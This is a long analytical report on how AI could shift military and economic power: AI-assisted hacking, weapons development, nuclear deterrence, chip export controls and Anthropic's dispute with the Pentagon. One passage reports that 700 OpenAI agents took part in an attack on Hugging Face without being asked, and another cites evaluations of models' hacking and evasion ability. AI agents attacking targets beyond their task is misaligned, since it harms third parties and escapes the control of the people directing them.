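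The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Better supporting software or a human guide might improve the results, and AISI didn't test how much the models could help a human hacker. An army would probably start by combining the two, with machines doing the long searches and an experienced officer deciding which systems to target.

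Human defenders would make repeated attempts risky. Suppose each attempt on a watched network has a 20% chance of alerting its staff, independently of the others. Ten attempts would then have an 89% chance of alerting them, and they could cut the attacker off. In AISI's earlier ranges, setting off an alarm had no consequences.

The newest models do not seem much better at hiding than their predecessors. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on tests of evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85% for Sol. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

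Military networks differ from simulated companies in other ways. Some have no connection to the internet, so an attacker may first need a spy or a compromised supplier. Others run unusual equipment with secret designs, such as radars, so a model can't easily practise attacking it. An attack may also have to work at a particular minute, such as when aircraft cross a border, whereas AISI's models did not have to finish at a set time.

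Secret systems can be poorly secured, though. GAO's 2018 report described a test in which two people took full control of an American weapon system within a day. Military networks probably range from very hard targets to easy ones, and outsiders can't tell which are which.

### Whether hacking can coerce a state

Lennart Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that cyber operations force a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. Hackers have to turn someone else's system against its owner, usually in secret. Working faster leaves less time to understand the system, so the effects may be weaker or spread where the attacker does not want them. Causing more damage takes longer or raises the risk of discovery and accidents.

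His evidence comes from Russian operations against Ukraine. In December 2015, after months of preparation, Russian hackers cut power to roughly 230,000 people, but only for a few hours. The NotPetya attack of June 2017 did far more damage, an estimated $10 billion worldwide, because it spread well beyond Ukraine, including to companies in Russia.

Automation lets attackers work faster. GPT-6.2 Astra took less than a day to learn an unfamiliar network and find a way through it. Running many copies could also increase the total damage by hitting many targets at once, even if no single attack did more damage. A state might therefore gain both speed and intensity, which is difficult for human teams under Maschmeyer's trade-off.

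Control is harder to automate. OpenAI did not ask its agents to attack Hugging Face, but 700 of them took part. If a government used such agents against an enemy's railways, they might also attack a neutral country's hospitals. Machine hackers could in principle improve control by checking each target more carefully than a hurried person would, but the Hugging Face attack gives little reason to trust them to do so yet.

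Even a well-controlled attack may not change an opponent's policy. In *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (2017), Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan set out requirements for coercion much like Schelling's, including that the victim must expect to be worse off resisting than giving in. They concluded that cyber power has limited coercive value alone but is more useful when combined with other kinds of power.

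A specific threat of a cyberattack helps the victim prevent it. If a state warns that it can switch off a particular power station, engineers will look for the vulnerability. A vaguer threat keeps the vulnerability secret but is less believable. Machine hackers could ease this problem by making vulnerabilities easier to replace. A state that found new ones every week could use one as a demonstration and still have others in reserve. This advantage would shrink if the victim's machines found and fixed them just as fast.

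A hacker's promise to stop is even harder to believe than a bomber's, because the victim can't easily check that an intruder has left, and checking is harder with a thousand intruders than with one. Running more copies of an AI hacker also doesn't raise the value of what the attacker can destroy. A victim with good backups that can restore service in two days may accept the outage rather than give up a province.

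Criminals use hacking to coerce their victims. In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the American east coast, paid about $4.4 million to a gang that had locked its computers. The demand was small compared with the cost of a long shutdown, and the gang could offer a tool for unlocking the files in return. Machine hackers could let a state make many such demands at once. But a government that gives way on territory or an alliance loses far more than a company that pays a ransom, and it has no assurance that the demands will stop.

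Recent attacks show that hackers with AI can disrupt governments. The Jakarta Post lists separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget reports that some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days. Such disruption could pressure a government, but only if the attacker also made a demand that the government could meet.

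Hacking may do more for a state that is already using force. Around the start of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia disabled thousands of satellite modems, including some that Ukraine's armed forces relied on. The attack was well timed, but it also cut the remote link to about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Russian troops could have used the confusion to advance on Kyiv, but they failed to take the city.

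## Faster weapons development, automated factories and the nuclear limit

In the wars in Iran and Ukraine, missiles and drones ran short before computing power did. According to the most ambitious version of the claim, machine workers could overcome such shortages by inventing cheaper weapons and then staffing the factories that make them. A lead in chips would then grow into a lead in science, industry and finally arms.

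*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. The world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total mental work that AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. So once AI does as much research as people, the combined effort would grow much faster than it does now. At ten times the historical pace, the Manhattan Project would have taken about three months from its launch to the bombing of Hiroshima.

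But most of the work of the Manhattan Project was industrial. By the end of 1945 the project had cost about $1.9 billion. The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made the uranium and plutonium accounted for over 80% of that, and Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bombs, accounted for about 4%. Machine physicists could have shortened the calculations, but somebody would still have had to build the plants and run them until they had made enough material for a bomb. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* itself predicts that mathematics and computational biology will speed up more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments.

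### From a design to a weapon in service

The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 that major American weapons programmes were expected to take almost 12 years on average to deliver a first version. Suppose five of those years go on work that a machine could do, such as design, software and paperwork, and seven go on building prototypes, testing them, setting up production and training crews. If the machine did its part instantly, the weapon would still take seven years. Delivering it ten times as fast would also require cutting those seven years to 14 months.

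Physical work can go much faster in an emergency. In early 1991 the US Air Force wanted a bomb that could reach deep Iraqi bunkers. Engineers produced one, the GBU-28, within weeks by packing explosive into old howitzer barrels and adding a laser guidance kit. They could do this because the barrels, the guidance technology, the aircraft and the trained crews already existed. Machine engineers would probably be most useful for combining existing technology in this way, which is also how Ukraine's drone makers keep up with Russian jamming.

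Simulation can replace some physical tests. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, and its laboratories use supercomputers to help check that the old designs still work. The laboratories can compare the simulations with data from more than 1,000 earlier explosions. Engineers have no such data for a missile made from a new heat-resistant material, so they have to fly it, and a failed flight can set them back by months.

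Factories also need materials and machine tools. For years the United States had only one domestic maker of ammonium perchlorate, which supplies the oxygen in most solid-fuel missiles, and a better missile design would not have increased the supply. Machine workers could draw up plans for a second plant and complete the permit applications in days, but builders would still need to build and equip it.

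Official procedures can also cause delays. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that the American drug regulator held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it has to give 15 days' notice of such meetings. A government at war could waive a rule like that.

Once the weapon exists, the armed forces have to learn to use it. If machines operate it, crews need less training, but commanders still need exercises to find out when they can rely on it. Horowitz found that this kind of organisational change can be harder for a rich state than paying for the equipment.

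### What AI has done in research so far

AI has had its best scientific results where a computer can do or check most of the work. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) cites OpenAI's discoveries in mathematics and physics, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. Drugs based on its predictions still need years of trials in patients.

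Machines can also carry out physical experiments. In 2023 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their A-Lab, where software plans experiments and robots perform them, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the data in 2024 and concluded that none of the compounds was new. They thought the software had misread its measurements, a mistake that a faster robot would repeat more often.

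These examples are weak evidence about weapons research, most of which is secret. In Epoch AI's tests of November 2026, no model met the standard for a human employee, even in desk research. It is therefore still a forecast that machines will be able to replace a whole team of weapons scientists.

### How much cheaper weapons could get

Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without progress in robotics. He uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration, sales and legal work another 21% to 22%. The other 31% to 51% goes mostly to making and launching rockets.

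These accounts alone don't support a tenfold saving. If research and administration became free, total costs would fall by a factor of two to a little over three. To reach a tenfold saving, the companies would also have to cut the cost of making and launching rockets by roughly 70% to 80%, and that cost includes materials and technicians' wages.

Pimpale argues that components would get cheaper too, because their prices include a lot of engineers' time. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out its orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its physical parts may cost only a few thousand. The argument is convincing for specialised parts made in small numbers, but less so for steel or explosives.

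If AI does make hardware cheaper, militaries may gain more by spending the savings on extra weapons than on better ones. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026), from the think tank RAND, recommends that American forces use AI to exploit large numbers. In its model, 950 cheap drones beat 300 superior jets that each destroy nine aircraft for every one lost, according to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*.

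Lanchester's square law gives the same result. The jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500. The jets would win against fewer than 900 drones. Under the linear law, where numbers count for less, they would easily beat all 950.

### Factories that build factories

The claim is most dramatic when applied to mass production. Forethought, a research institute, set out the idea in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* describes three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots and automated factories build more of themselves, and eventually machines assemble products atom by atom. Nobody has yet built a factory that can copy itself without people, or one that assembles products atom by atom.

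The economic argument is that machines could remove the limit that a shortage of workers puts on growth. If a country doubles its factories, it soon lacks workers to run them, because it can't use its output to make more adults. If chips and robots can do the work, the country can use its output to double its workers as well as its factories, and so double its output. More machine researchers would also find better techniques, so output would more than double. Robots may get cheaper as factories make more of them, in which case each doubling would take less time than the one before.

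*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considers nine objections to this argument, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and finds most of them unlikely to settle the question. It concludes that explosive growth is plausible but that high confidence in it is unwarranted. One reason for doubt is that techniques get harder to improve. Bloom and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that it took 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip as in the early 1970s.

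The value of a head start depends on how fast output grows. Suppose two countries follow the same growth path a year apart. If output grows by 3% a year, the leader produces 1.03 times as much as the follower. The leader produces twice as much if output doubles every year, and 4,096 times as much if it doubles every month. The ratio stays constant as long as the growth rate does.

The gap widens if the leader grows faster than the follower. If two economies start at the same size, and one doubles every year while the other doubles every two years, then after six years the first will have grown 64-fold and the second eightfold, making the first eight times as large.

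The country with the most chips may not be the one whose industry doubles fastest. According to the International Federation of Robotics, China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, almost nine times as many as the United States, which installed about 34,000. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial race.

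### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks whether a leader could become dominant without attacking anyone. It uses a model in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. Suppose the leader starts with an output of 8 and the follower with 1. By the time the leader doubles to 16, the follower has reached only 1.07. When the leader reaches 80, the follower is at 1.13, and the ratio of their outputs has risen from 8 to 71. The formula eventually gives infinite output, so it can only describe the period before physical limits slow growth.

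Trade changes the result, because countries that trade freely grow as one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the countries that produce the rest could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the others.

Forethought thinks the United States could reach about 70% of world output, by analogy with Britain's eightfold rise in the industrial revolution. The estimate works if American output rises eightfold relative to everyone else's, since a 25% share cannot itself rise eightfold. The ratio would then go from 1:3 to 8:3, a share of 73%.

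No country makes everything it needs, so a sudden end to trade would badly hurt the leading country. Forethought considers a case in which output everywhere falls to a third of its previous level. If the leading country's economy then doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months, so its government might accept the loss.

The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that followers can copy the leader. They can take apart a robot, hack a laboratory or train their own models on a better model's answers. If output doubles every year and a follower adopts every technique six months late, it still produces 71% as much as the leader.

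American companies would also want to sell their machine workers abroad, because most of the world's factories are there. A German factory directed by American AI would build its robots in Germany. Forethought therefore concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely case is that the United States and its allies extend their export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian states.

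Forethought calls all this speculative and acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. Its other scenarios are even more speculative. A leader might make its advantage permanent by seizing the resources of the solar system, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. A single company might turn $1 trillion of self-copying machinery into $512 trillion by doubling it every month for nine months, which would exceed the $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. But Forethought expects machinery to double only about once a year soon after AGI. The essay also leaves out military intervention, although rivals who saw such growth coming might try to sabotage it.

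### The superweapon list

A new weapon might give a state dominance sooner than economic growth could. Hendrycks and colleagues list possible "superweapons" that advanced AI might help to invent. Some would let a state subdue its rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence, and others would overturn it. The list is conjecture and gives no designs, costs or dates. The requirements in the table are much harder to meet than you would guess from the weapons' names.

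| Proposed weapon | What it would have to achieve |
|---|---|
| Cyberweapon against infrastructure | Shut down most of a country's power, water and communications at once, and keep them down despite repairs |
| Electromagnetic pulse devices | Disable electronics over a wide area, including shielded military equipment |
| Next-generation drones | Keep getting through defences that adapt, while factories replace the losses |
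| "Transparent ocean" | Track every enemy missile submarine at the same time |
| Finding mobile launchers | Tell every launcher from its decoys and follow it until a warhead arrives |
| "Fog of war machine" | Deceive enemy sensors and commanders without frightening them into a launch |
| Missile defence | Stop nearly every warhead that survives a first strike |

Deception might help the weaker side more than the stronger one. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who co-wrote its 2026 report, has argued that states could use AI to improve military deception and so offset better surveillance. A weaker nuclear state could use AI in this way to hide its missiles.

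Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a state with sole possession of superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work) might be as overwhelming as the Spanish conquistadors were to the Aztecs. But superior weapons were only part of the reason the Spanish won. They also had tens of thousands of indigenous allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population.

### Why a weaker nuclear state can refuse

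A country that produced most of the world's goods might still be unable to coerce a rival whose nuclear forces could survive an attack and retaliate. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, made this argument in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and explained it in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Once both sides can retaliate, the outcome of a dispute depends less on which is stronger than on which is willing to take the greater risk.

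Suppose a strong state wants something from a weaker, nuclear-armed state. It values that gain at 100 and would count losing several of its own cities as a loss of 10,000. If pressing the demand carries more than a 1% risk of nuclear retaliation against those cities, the strong state does better to drop it, even if it would win every battle. The weaker state's threat to retaliate is most believable when its territory or its government's survival is at stake, because it might prefer a nuclear war to giving those up.

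Winter-Levy's examples are North Korea and Russia, whose economy he puts at a fifteenth the size of America's. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output but little ability to coerce it. Their economic advantage is far greater than the 8 to 1 in the growth example.

A state could escape this limit by destroying the rival's whole arsenal at once, cutting the communications that carry the order to retaliate, or intercepting the missiles that survive a first strike.

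Each of these has to work almost perfectly. Suppose a rival has 300 single-warhead missiles, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The attacker has only a 5% chance of destroying them all. If its defences also stop 90% of the survivors, the chance that no warhead gets through rises to 74%, which still leaves about a one-in-four risk of losing a city.

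In reality, the failures would probably happen together, for example if one kind of decoy fooled the same AI model everywhere. The chance of complete success would then be higher, but a failure could leave dozens of missiles intact.

### Finding submarines and launchers

Seawater blocks radar, so navies search for submarines mostly by listening, and the sea is noisy. Modern missile submarines are so quiet that a British and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009. AI could combine faint clues from sonar, from detectors that sense how a steel hull disturbs the earth's magnetic field, and from satellite radar that may pick up a submarine's wake.

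Pimpale would add satellites that look for submarines with laser pulses, which can reach depths of about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine the satellites found.

Winter-Levy doubts that this would be enough. Most underwater drones have little endurance and can't communicate far without giving themselves away, and an enemy can sabotage sensors placed near its coast. It can also mislead sensors by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. He cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. More chips help separate a signal from noise only if a sensor has picked up the signal.

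The Cold War offers some support for the other side. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet navy was slow to adapt, so a weaker state can evidently fall behind for years. But the United States never came close to being able to destroy all the submarines at once.

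Mobile launchers are a more promising target. AI can search satellite pictures for them much faster than people can, and developers can train it on pictures of launchers in military parades. Launchers are still difficult targets because they keep moving after someone has spotted them.

Suppose a launcher drives at 60 kilometres an hour in an unknown direction, and a nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within three kilometres. If the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the launcher could be anywhere within 30 kilometres, and the attacker needs about 100 warheads to cover that circle. Pimpale says a missile fired on a low trajectory from a submarine 2,000 kilometres away could arrive in ten minutes, in which case the attacker would need about 11. With continuous tracking and a warhead that could change course in flight, the attacker might need only one.

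The launcher's owner has cheap countermeasures. If the launcher drives twice as fast, the attacker needs four times as many warheads. Thomas MacDonald, a nuclear weapons researcher whom Lalwani cites, suggests netting over roads, decoy vehicles and, in a crisis, attacks on the satellites. Geist argues that parts of the search for launchers may be too hard to compute even for very advanced AI, though Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far.

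### Stopping the missiles or the order to fire

A missile defence has less than 30 minutes to detect an attack, tell warheads from decoys and hit objects moving at about 20 times the speed of sound. AI could improve its ability to track warheads and distinguish them from decoys, but the defender still has to build the interceptors. According to Winter-Levy, an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but would not stop Russia's would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

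Pimpale hopes that automated engineering will make interceptors cheap enough to put tens of thousands of them in orbit. In his illustration, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so the defender has to spend more than the attacker. He then supposes that interceptors cost $100,000, which would give the defender the advantage. That would take a hundredfold reduction, but he forecasts a tenfold one, which would only bring an interceptor down to the price of a missile. The defender would also need several interceptors for each missile, because most interceptors in low orbit are over the wrong part of the earth at any given moment.

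A rival facing a perfect missile defence could still deliver nuclear weapons by other routes. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would supposedly travel thousands of miles to its target, and a state could also smuggle a bomb into a port.

Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command systems, but attackers can't rehearse against the real network without risking a war. States also prepare for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may instruct the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system to trigger retaliation if an attack killed the leadership.

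### What a leader might do with a partial advantage

A president would have to risk the country on a system that nobody had tested at full scale. The United States had a nuclear monopoly until 1949 and did not use it to disarm the Soviet Union. Pimpale thinks that very accurate, low-yield warheads could weaken this restraint by reducing the deaths from a disarming strike to tens of thousands. That estimate excludes deaths from any missiles the victim fired back.

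Strategists disagree about whether a partial advantage is worth having. Many academics think that destroying 90% of an arsenal achieves little, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the attacker. American policy has long aimed to limit the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If that view is right, AI could make American threats more believable even if it couldn't find every enemy submarine.

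Rivals would have years to respond to a network of ocean sensors or thousands of orbiting interceptors, because they could see them being built. Better software for analysing existing satellite pictures is much harder to notice. 80,000 Hours reports Winter-Levy's concern that a sudden advance of this kind could make an arsenal vulnerable before its owner knew. A large stock of chips would help most with such software, because analysis is the part of the work that chips can take over from people.

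A rival can become frightened without proof. Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to find submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence that it can retaliate. The state might then build more missiles, allow junior officers to launch them, or plan to fire at the first warning of an attack. These steps would make the state harder to disarm but also make an accidental war more likely.

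Nuclear weapons also protect only what their owner would risk a nuclear war to keep. Russia's nuclear arsenal has not stopped Ukraine from sending thousands of attack drones into Russia. So a state with far more chips and factories than its rivals could win lesser disputes with nuclear powers and put heavy pressure on states without nuclear weapons. States without them can still resist, as Iran did in 2026 when it refused to reopen the Strait of Hormuz on American terms.

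## Chips and data centres as leverage and as targets

The AI chip supply chain has a few chokepoints, most of them in the United States or in countries friendly to it. A state that controls one can threaten to withhold chips from its rivals, much as Iran's control of the Strait of Hormuz, a narrow passage for oil that other countries needed, helped it resist the United States. But the chips are housed in data centres, large buildings that an enemy can find and attack.

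### Who can cut off the supply

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by joining the hubs that most others use. A state with legal authority over a hub can spy on what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut a rival out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

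One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use for international payments. In 2012 SWIFT cut off Iranian banks under American and European pressure. It reconnected most of them in 2016, after Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme.

The chip industry has even fewer hubs than banking. IAPS estimates that Nvidia has 80% to 95% of the market for AI chips, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced processors, including those that Nvidia and Google design. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. The United States can restrict sales by companies in Taiwan and the Netherlands because its export rules cover many foreign goods made with American technology, but it still needs friendly governments to cooperate. At Washington's urging,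 the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling these machines to China.

How quickly a cut-off hurts depends on what the victim loses.

| What someone can withhold | Who controls it | When the victim feels the loss |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Nvidia and TSMC | When it next needs to enlarge or replace its stock |
| Machines for making chips | ASML and a few other suppliers | Over years, as its own factories fall behind |
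| Rented computing | Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft | At once |
| New AI models | Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic | Over months, as its old model falls behind |

A chip keeps working after its maker's government imposes an embargo, so a state with a large stock can hold out for a while. A customer who rents computing power can lose access the day an embargo begins. By renting American chips in foreign data centres, Chinese companies have found a gap in the export controls but also given the United States a new way to put pressure on them.

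Governments can restrict AI models as well as chips. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in June 2026 and lifted them 18 days later.

### What the controls denied China

In October 2022 the United States stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to China and restricted sales of the equipment for making similar ones. Nvidia then designed slower chips that stayed just within the limits, including the H800, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. The United States banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023, so Nvidia designed another chip, the H20.

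The Trump administration halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then allowed them again that summer in return for 15% of the revenue. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, about six times as powerful as the H20, if the government received 25%. The Commerce Department began considering licences case by case in January 2026, but Chinese customs officials reportedly told shipping agents that month that H200s could not enter the country.

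Smugglers were already getting chips into China without permission. On the day of Trump's announcement, the Justice Department said it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, or less than 1% of Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

The controls still seem to have denied China a lot of computing power. China and a few other restricted countries used to provide 20% to 25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned about 5% of the world's AI chips, or roughly 8% counting smuggled chips. Shares of sales and of chips owned are not strictly comparable, but if China had kept buying at its old rate, it would probably have at least twice as many chips as it does.

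IAPS disputes the view that the shortage helped China by forcing its engineers to be efficient. It argues that a company with more chips can use the same methods to train larger models, and that companies would be selling their chips if scarcity were an advantage. This is the stronger argument, at least while chips remain hard to buy. In support of the other view, DeepSeek-V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4 for about a tenth of the training cost, and John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution argued in an essay IAPS cites that China would be formidable once it had both efficient methods and its own advanced chips.

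### What the controls changed

Denying a rival chips resembles what Schelling called brute force. Coercion requires a demand that the victim can satisfy, and the 2022 US export controls came with none. American officials said they wanted to keep as large a lead as possible. They never offered to lift the controls if China, for example, sent fewer warplanes towards Taiwan.

China did change its behaviour, but mostly in ways that made it harder to coerce. In May 2024 it set up a fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for its chip industry. It also discouraged its companies from buying the H20. Each time the United States uses a chokepoint, it gives the target country another reason to find a way round it, so a threat to cut off chips may give more leverage before the United States carries it out.

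China then used a chokepoint of its own. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for the strong magnets in cars, missiles and fighter aircraft. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of them. Ford had to close a Chicago car factory for a week in May because it lacked magnets.

In late September the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on its blacklist. China answered on 9 October with much broader controls on rare earths, under which it would generally refuse licences for foreign military use. Three weeks later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to suspend both measures for a year.

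This is the clearest case of successful coercion in the dispute, and China's leverage came from metal. China threatened immediate harm, made clear what it objected to and could credibly offer to stop. Although the United States had a much larger lead in chips, it gave way on a restriction meant to protect that lead. China had to suspend its own new controls in return, so the result was more a bargain than a surrender.

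Chips have worked better as leverage over countries that want to buy them and can choose their partners. G42, the leading AI company in the UAE, depended on American chips but also used Chinese equipment and owned shares in Chinese companies. Under American pressure, it agreed to phase out the equipment and sold the shares, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. The demand was specific, compliance did not threaten the UAE's security, and the reward was large, whereas China could expect no such reward for giving up its military ambitions.

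An embargo can also provoke its target to fight. IAPS cites the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941 as evidence that states can control a strategic resource. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December and seized the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies early in 1942. China could not so easily capture TSMC's factories in working order, because they depend on foreign parts, software and engineers. But if China expected never to get advanced chips from Taiwan, it would have less to lose from a war that destroyed the factories.

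### Anthropic against the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic tried to bargain with the American military over the use of its AI model, Claude. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the most detailed account. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in mass surveillance.

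On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would either label the company a supply-chain risk and bar it from military work, or treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply it without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, the day before the United States attacked Iran, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk label.

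Anthropic controlled much less than the argument suggested. The Pentagon had claimed that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but Lin found that the government had not rebutted Anthropic's evidence to the contrary. Once the model is on a military system, it does not change, and Anthropic can't see the users' questions, edit the answers or turn it off. The two restrictions were contractual promises that Anthropic could not enforce technically.

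Anthropic's leverage was its ability to withhold its next model. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, an army that keeps the same model for a year will have one that handles tasks only an eighth as long as the newest can. That would be a serious threat from the only supplier, but Anthropic was a poor chokepoint because the Pentagon had several substitutes. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and by 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with xAI, Google and six other companies for its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho.

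Even so, the Pentagon couldn't replace Claude quickly. A memorandum of 5 March gave its departments 180 days, until 1 September, to do so. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a migration still under way later that month. A Pentagon official has since confirmed that it is complete, according to *Pentagon trucuje. Nedostal plný přístup k AI od Anthropicu, tak se pomstil* (EuroZprávy.cz) and a Czech summary of BBC reporting. The summary attributes the delay to Claude's deep integration into Maven. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier rather than exploit this dependence during the war.

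A cloud company has more leverage over its customers than a model developer does, because it runs the computers. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft could do this without anyone's cooperation, but its leverage also depended on how easily the unit could find another host, and the unit had reportedly planned to move the data to Amazon.

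Two courts have ruled on the Pentagon's labels for Anthropic, which were issued under different laws. On 27 August Judge Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She also held that the first law, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary", did not cover Anthropic. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second label by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers risks from "any person" and, in the majority's view, requires no hostile intent.

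The majority thought that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even if the company could not alter the model afterwards. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one government agency. Lin had given that incident little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The dissenting appeals judge believed that the second law, like the first, required malice.

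Lin's injunction against the first label remains in force, but the second label lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic out of its contracts. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

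Whether or not the label was justified, the majority had a point about training. A developer's training influences what a model will refuse to do, and an army that buys the model gets those refusals too. The army can look for them in advance, and the Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it, but no test covers every order a commander might give in a war. An army could avoid some of this dependence by training its own model or adapting an open-weight one, but it would need chips and engineers to do either.

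Anthropic kept its restrictions on Claude, but the Pentagon did not accept them. Anthropic says the ban cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but it could evidently afford to refuse. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the company raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November. Its Pentagon agreement had been worth at most $200 million. A company that depended on military contracts would have found it much harder to refuse.

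### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

Before dawn on 1 March 2026, the day after the war began, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE. Chan (2026), in *Iran’s revenge*, reports that a drone landing nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from the firefighting caused further damage. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that banking, payment and delivery services failed across the region. Amazon told customers to move their work elsewhere. It reported progress on repairs in the UAE by 3 March, but did not say when it would finish.

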